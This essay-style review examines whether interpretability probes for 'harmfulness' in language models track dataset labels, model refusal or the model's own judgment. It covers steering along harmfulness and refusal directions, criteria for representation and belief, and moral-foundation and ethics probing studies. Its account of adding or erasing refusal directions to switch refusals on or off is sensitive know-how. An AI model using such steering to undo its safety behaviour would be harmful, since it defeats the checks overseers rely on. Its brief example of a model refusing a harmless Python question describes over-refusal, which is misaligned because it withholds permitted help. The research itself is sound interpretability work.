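This is a disputed-item test in which the two candidates are the dataset's label and the model's behavior. The activations follow the label at the first token and the behavior at the second, where researchers usually read them. A "harmfulness" probe trained at the second token, on requests that the model had handled correctly, could easily detect refusal instead.

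The post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises another possible explanation for the second column. The activations there might still reflect harmfulness, and the model might accept some harmful requests because it has misjudged them by that point. To rule this out, the researchers used steering. They computed a harmfulness direction from the clusters at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse, so steering on ordinary requests could not show that the directions had different effects.

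The inverted-reply test can separate the candidate concepts by adding a question to the request: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." In a model's replies, "Certainly" normally signals compliance and "No" signals refusal, but here "Certainly" means that the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with requests about a cake and a bomb.

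| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| How to make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer about the cake to "Certainly". If it only promoted words of refusal, the answer would have stayed "No". It doesn't only promote the word "Certainly" either, because it leads to refusals on ordinary requests.

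The refusal direction leaves the answer about the cake at "No", which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the model still judges the request harmless. This is weak evidence on its own, because a direction that pushes the model toward saying "No" could hide a change in judgment. The answer about the bomb is more informative. It changes from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that made requests seem more harmful should have kept it at "Certainly". The change is what one would expect if the direction mainly promotes the words that models use to refuse. Zhao has since suggested that models learn to use those words to refuse particular prompts.

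### Whose category "harmful" is

The harmful and harmless labels in the four groups come from the datasets, not from the model. Safety datasets generally define harm by a list of topics their creators forbid. *SORRY-Bench*, for example, uses a taxonomy of 44 potentially unsafe topics. When this kind of label and the model's behavior disagree, activations at the end of a request cluster by the label. But the clusters can't show whether the activations follow the label or the model's own judgment of harm, because none of the four groups isolates requests on which those two differ.

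Steering along the harmfulness direction affects the judgment the model gives in answer to the inverted question, so the direction is more than a summary of the dataset's labels. But a direction can affect the model's judgment without matching it on requests where the model and the dataset's creators disagree.

A direct test would be to ask the model the inverted question without steering. The model's answer, the dataset's label, and whether the model refuses or complies would together sort the requests into eight groups. The informative groups are those where the model's answer differs from the label. If the activations at the end of these requests fall into the cluster that matches the model's answer, the direction follows the model's judgment. If they fall into the other cluster, the direction follows the dataset creators' category or something in the text that correlates with it.

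The wording of the question also matters, because "Could this user prompt cause harm?" is about a possibility. A model could truthfully answer "Certainly" for a request it would not refuse. The model may also answer by predicting what people would say. Adding a second question, such as "Would most people consider this request harmful?", would identify the requests on which the model's own verdict differs from its prediction of other people's. Without such requests, we can't tell whether a probe has found the model's verdict or its prediction.

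The clusters might also reflect surface cues, a risk that *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* points out for directions of this kind. The harmless requests that a model refuses probably contain alarming words, yet at the end of the request they fall closer to the harmless cluster. This is evidence that the clusters don't simply reflect vocabulary. *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger* compares requests such as how to make a bomb and how to make a candle, and suggests that an apparent harmfulness direction may come from confusing a request's style with its content. But the direction in that paper came from pairs of refusing and complying phrases, so it probably resembles Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction more than their harmfulness direction.

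There may also be no single harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness direction can vary between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. A researcher should therefore check the disputed items by category. A probe might match the model's judgment on weapons and the annotators' on insults, and an average over both categories would hide the difference.

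### What each result means

Suppose that the activations contain two numbers. The first reflects the model's judgment and averages 3 for texts the model judges harmful and −3 for texts it judges harmless. The second reflects the annotators' concept and averages 1 and −1 for texts they judge harmful and harmless. A difference-in-means probe trained on texts where the two judgments agree gets the weights (6, 2). For texts that only the model judges harmful, the numbers average 3 and −1, so the average score is 6 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 16. This score is positive, so the probe gives the model's answer.

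It does so because the first number varies more. If the averages were reversed, the same method would give the annotators' answer. Lu derives the general rule that, when each candidate has its own direction, this kind of probe follows the direction that separates the activations more widely. Other training methods also take account of random variation, but none takes account of later layers, which could compute the refusal entirely from the second number.

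If the probe gives the model's answer on disputed items, the model's judgment, or something closely tied to it, is easier to read at that layer. This doesn't show whether the model uses it. In one of Jayabahu's models, when the secret bit was 1, steering along the probe that read the truth almost perfectly varied the rate of truthful answers to rivals only from 0.365 to 0.524. Steering along the ally-trained probe, which ranked the truth backward on rival prompts, varied it from 0.161 to 0.929.

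| Result on disputed items | Most likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The probe gives the model's answer on most items of both kinds | The model's judgment is easier to read than the annotators' concept | Whether changing the direction changes the model's judgment |
| It gives the annotators' answer on most items of both kinds | The annotators' concept, or text features that predict it, is easier to read; the model may still have a judgment of its own | Whether a probe trained with the model's labels can read that judgment |
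| It calls nearly all disputed items harmful, or nearly all harmless | The cutoff is unsuitable, or the probe has learned a broader or narrower rule than either side's | AUC between the two kinds of dispute |
| It is split about evenly within both kinds | It combines the two concepts, follows a third feature, or many of the disputes are false | New labels for the same items, and results by category |
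| The answer changes with the layer or training sample | Both concepts may be readable, and the agreed items do not settle which one the probe finds | The range over many probes, and probes trained on some disputed items |
| The text-encoder baseline gives the same answers as often | The text alone can explain the result | Disputed items with closely matched wording |
| The probe does poorly even on held-out agreed items | The test says nothing about either concept | A different layer, method or set of labels |

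## Testing whether the model uses what the probe found

In machine learning, people often call any vector inside a network a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for a state that helps explain how a system does something. Someone who claims that a model "represents harm" usually means the stricter sense, because the claim is supposed to explain why the model refuses one request and answers another. Disputed items can show that a probe follows the model's judgment, but not that the model uses what the probe found.

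### Criteria for representation and belief

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from the philosophical literature. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

- the activations carry information about the property;
- the model uses that information to perform its task;
- the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

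Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. In one of her examples, a model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explains the error only if some state in the model normally tracks parts of speech, later layers use that state, and the state had the wrong value for this sentence. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition.

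*Representation in large language models* (2025) has a nearly identical condition on information but leaves out misrepresentation. It argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so a test for representation doesn't need to mention errors. But errors are especially informative for probes trained on people's labels, because the annotators and the model may make different ones.

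*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for treating an internal state as a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about things we expect the model to know.
- **Coherence:** it respects negation and "and", and it stays the same when a sentence is reworded. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
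- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state as it would on a belief. If a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day, pushing its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity should make it recommend something else.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because in any set of settled facts, the true statements are also the ones that are true and easy to verify online, or true and believed by most Westerners. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to the test data for a published truth probe, and its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

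Harm doesn't fit the accuracy standard well, because Herrmann and Levinstein exclude contested claims from accuracy tests, and in uncontested cases the annotators' concept of harm and the model's own give the same answer. Harding's third criterion is more useful here, because a probe that reads the model's own variable should reflect the model's mistakes rather than the annotators'. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process because it misinterprets the question as being about a snake. Annotators would label the question harmless, but a probe that reads the model's variable should give it a high harm score. The same probe should give a low score to the "buzz off" message that Aegis's annotators labeled as harassment, if the model doesn't represent the message as harmful.

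A model can also refuse because it applies a stricter standard, not because it misread the question. Adding "Python is a programming language" to the question would help distinguish these cases. If the model had misread the question, it should stop refusing and the probe's score should fall. If it was refusing the question as people meant it, the refusal and the score should stay about the same.

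### Tests that leave the activations alone

The simplest test is to paraphrase each item and compare the probe's scores for the two versions. Large differences show that the probe depends on wording. The researcher should also record the model's judgment of both versions, because a paraphrase may change it. If the judgment changes, the score from a probe for the model's own variable should change too, and a perfectly stable score would be evidence that the probe does not track that variable.

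*Conditional probing* (2021) makes the text-encoder baseline stricter by measuring how much a representation adds to what the baseline already predicts. For a harm probe, a researcher could train one probe on the encoder's vector and another on that vector joined to the model's activations, then compare their scores. If the activations add nothing, the probe gives no evidence of anything specific to this model. But a good text encoder has also learned from human writing, so a high baseline score doesn't show that the probe relies only on surface cues.

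Harm depends on circumstances, so it also makes sense to change the context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, did this with truth probes on four models of 7 or 13 billion parameters. They put a relevant premise, such as whether December falls in New York's winter, before a statement about when New York's days are shortest. The premise effect is

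PE = score after the affirmed premise − score with no premise

They then measured how far the score moved after an unrelated premise, or one made of random characters, and expressed that shift as a multiple of PE. The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but their scores often also moved after premises that should have made no difference.

Suppose a harm probe's score for a question about explosives falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when the user mentions working in a quarry, and to 0.7 when the user mentions the weather. The irrelevant sentence about the weather lowers the score half as much as the one about the quarry, so much of the drop to 0.5 may have nothing to do with quarries. To find out whether the quarry should matter by the model's own standard, the researcher can compare the model's decisions with and without the quarry sentence.

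### Erasing and steering

The remaining tests change the activations and observe what the model does. Let ŵ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Erasing it from an activation vector h gives

h′ = h − (ŵ·h)ŵ

Afterwards, ŵ·h′ is 0 for every text, so the probe gives every text the same score. If erasing the direction harms the model's judgments more than erasing random directions does, the model probably needed something along that direction. If nothing changes, the model didn't need the direction at that point. It may still have used it, because other directions can carry the same information and later layers can recompute it. For instance, Gemma kept nearly all its choices between tasks after Gilg and colleagues deleted a direction that could steer those choices.

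Steering adds a vector instead:

h′ = h + αv

Here v has length 1 and α sets the strength, with a negative α pushing the opposite way. The probe's raw score, w·h + b, changes by α(w·v), which is the same for every text.

The probe's weights are not always the best choice for v. Suppose one activation is the model's estimate of harm plus some noise, and a second is the same noise alone. The best probe has weights (1, −1), since subtracting the second activation cancels the noise. But harmful and harmless texts differ on average only in the first activation, so steering along (1, −1) also changes the second, which is unrelated to harm. The difference-in-means direction, (1, 0), avoids this. Schouten and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which difference-in-means directions were the most effective at making a model call false statements true.

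A steering experiment needs to compare the probe's direction with random directions of the same length, push both ways at several strengths, and check that the model keeps its other abilities. It also has to distinguish a change in the model's judgment from a change in which words it tends to produce, as the inverted-reply test does. Schouten and colleagues did this without using the model's output. They moved a premise's activations along the truth direction and measured where the next statement's activations fell along the same direction. Their results suggest that the models use these directions to draw inferences from context.

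### Five ethical frameworks

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, used ETHICS, a collection of labeled scenarios for five approaches to ethics. They turned every item into a question with two possible answers, A and B:

- Deontology, or ethics based on rules: should this scenario occur, given an excuse?
- Utilitarianism, or ethics based on consequences: which of two scenarios is preferable?
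- Virtue: does this behavior reflect this trait?
- Justice: is this scenario just?
- Commonsense: is this morally acceptable?

For each framework, Xu and colleagues trained a logistic probe at every layer of six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the activations at the prompt's last token. In Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy reached 95% for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. They then tested each probe on the other frameworks' questions. The deontology probe was right on 67% of the virtue questions, but the commonsense probe was right on only 51% of the justice questions, about the same as guessing. Confidence remained high even when the probes failed. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models don't represent ethics on a single scale from bad to good.

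The wording of the questions could also explain some of these failures. If a virtue question asks whether a liar's behavior shows dishonesty, the correct answer can be yes even though lying is wrong. A probe that measured only good and bad would fail on that question, whether or not the model had a separate concept of virtue. This explanation works less well for the commonsense and justice sets, which both ask whether something is all right, although they differ in wording and format.

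The study also compared the probes with the models' behavior. It scored the conflict between the deontology and utilitarianism probes on each scenario as

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

where p_d and p_u are the two probes' probabilities and c = 2|p − 0.5| is each probe's confidence. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 give 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. When three of the models answered each scenario ten times, their answers varied more on scenarios with high conflict (correlations of 0.29 to 0.36). However, difficult scenarios could confuse both the probes and the model, and Xu and colleagues had not controlled for difficulty.

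After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran two more tests and reported the results among its limitations. When they rephrased the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly. When they steered along the probes' directions, the models shifted between answering A and answering B, but their ethical accuracy did not improve. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes capture the task's structure rather than its ethical content.

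The paraphrase result is strong evidence that the probes depended on ETHICS's wording, though it would be stronger if it included how often the models' own answers changed. The steering result is harder to interpret because steering adds the same vector to every item. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time whether the correct answer is A or B. Steering toward A might raise this to 95% where A is correct and lower it to 65% where B is correct, so overall accuracy would stay at 80%. This could happen whether the direction encoded the model's moral verdict as a letter or just the letter.

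For utilitarianism, the labels make it likely that the probe found a direction for the answer's letter. Xu and colleagues randomized the order of the scenarios in each pair and used the label 1 when the pleasant one was A. This stops a probe from succeeding just by learning that one position is usually correct, but the probe still learns to predict the letter of the correct answer, which the model may be about to write. A clearer test would present each pair in both orders and steer only the tokens of one scenario, as in the experiments on choices between tasks. If the direction represents how good a scenario is, the model should choose the steered scenario more often whether it is A or B.

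### Five moral foundations

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) report much more positive results in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity. They started with one-sentence vignettes from psychology, such as one in which a woman comments loudly on another woman's weight, which violates Care. GPT-5 mini wrote more vignettes and human experts reviewed them, bringing the total to about 200 for each foundation and about 200 for breaches of mere social convention. At each layer of 14 models, Yu and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each foundation by comparing its vignettes with the breaches of convention.

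To compare the directions with human judgments, Yu and colleagues used Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral foundation. In all seven base models, every direction separated posts about its foundation from non-moral posts with an AUC above 0.55, and the best base model averaged 0.66. These scores are modest and probably inflated, because the study reports each direction at the layer where it separated the posts best. The study also kept only posts with a single, high-confidence label, which probably removed many of the posts on which people and the models would disagree.

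The resemblance to human moral psychology is only partial. The theory groups Fairness with Care, but Fairness was closer to Authority than to Care in 12 of the 14 models. Loyalty and Authority were close together in all 14.

In the steering experiment, Yu and colleagues added each direction to the activations at the prompt's last token while the models rated items on a moral questionnaire from 1 to 5. The strength ranged from −20% to +20% of the activations' average length. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the foundation's score rose almost linearly with the strength. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

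The 68 successes are weaker evidence than they seem. For each combination, Yu and colleagues tried every layer, discarded those where the response was not close to linear or went the wrong way, and kept the one with the steepest slope. Small changes to activations often have roughly linear effects, so a random direction might well pass this test in at least one of several dozen layers. Steering with random directions would show how often this happens, but they don't report doing so.

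Another of their experiments is more convincing. They computed a direction from Authority to Care, used the moral questionnaire to choose a layer, and steered the models along that direction as the models answered a different questionnaire about general values. Pushing toward Care should raise the scores for values like benevolence and lower those for values like tradition. Across six predictions and 14 models, 64 of 84 changes had the predicted sign. A random direction would be right about half the time, since the choice of layer did not depend on these answers. But the 84 results overlap, because two of the six scores summarize groups of values that include the other four. The scoring also subtracts each model's average rating, so some values must fall when others rise. On a question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models moved as predicted.

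### Why the two studies differ

| | Xu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the labels record | The correct answer to a question | The kind of violation in a vignette |
| How they found the direction | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
| Test on other text | Paraphrases of the same scenarios | Reddit posts |
| Steering outcome | Accuracy | Average ratings |
| Most useful missing control | Each pair of scenarios in both orders | Random directions |

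Much of the difference probably comes from the labels. Every moral vignette describes a violation, so a direction that separates Care from social convention only has to represent what the violation is about, such as someone's suffering, and not a verdict on whether an act is wrong. Most of the ETHICS questions ask for a verdict. A model could represent moral subject matter stably even if probes for its verdicts depended heavily on wording, which would explain both studies' results.

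The moral-foundations study also had a more favorable outcome measure. Adding one vector to every item can easily raise an average rating, but it is unlikely to raise accuracy when the correct answers are split between A and B. The difference-in-means method may also have helped.

The studies don't contradict each other, and neither shows whose concept its probes found. Psychologists defined the five foundations, and people labeled the Reddit posts. As with the harmfulness direction, the steering effects don't show that the model would sort violations the way those people did.

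### What causal tests can miss

Suppose a model estimates how strongly people would disapprove of a request and refuses when the estimate is high. Steering along the direction that encodes this estimate would change the model's refusals, even though the direction represents people's disapproval rather than a separate standard of the model's own. Yu and colleagues' results fit this possibility, because the directions also appeared in base models, which have no assistant character.

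A researcher could test what a direction represents by steering along it and asking the model for its own verdict and for the verdict it predicts most people would give. If only its own verdict changes, the direction more likely represents the model's own judgment. If both change, the model may base its verdict on its prediction about people, or the direction may affect the two answers separately.

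Steering can also produce the expected change by disturbing something other than the probed concept. A direction that made a model give higher ratings to everything would raise its Care score, so a researcher should check whether the other scores rise as much. Strong steering may also push activations outside the range that ordinary text produces, and the model's response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works.

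The directions for different variables can partly overlap. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe for each of six moral foundations to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones. The six directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. At a similarity of 0.26, steering a distance α along the Care direction also moves the activations 0.26α along another foundation's direction. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the shared part might reflect emotional intensity instead of morality. Steering again after removing the average of the other five directions from the Care direction would show how much of the steering effect depends on the shared part.

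A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because the researcher may have used the wrong layer or strength. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, used probes to find where models encode the ethical framework they are applying at each step of their reasoning. The probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama 3.3 70B but at layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5 72B. Huang and colleagues distinguish between layers where the framework can be read and layers where it can be changed. In Qwen, steering strengthened the link between keeping to one framework and answering correctly, but in Llama it removed that link.

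Xu and colleagues do not report which layer or strength they used in their steering test. The shift between A and B shows that the steering was strong enough to affect the output, but the models may have finished judging the scenarios at an earlier layer or token. A negative result would be stronger evidence after a search over layers, tokens and strengths. It would also help to show that the same setup can change something simpler. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, changing the representation of "People" from plural to singular should make a model continue with "is" instead of "are". If this works but steering along the harm direction has no effect at any layer, the method is less likely to be at fault.
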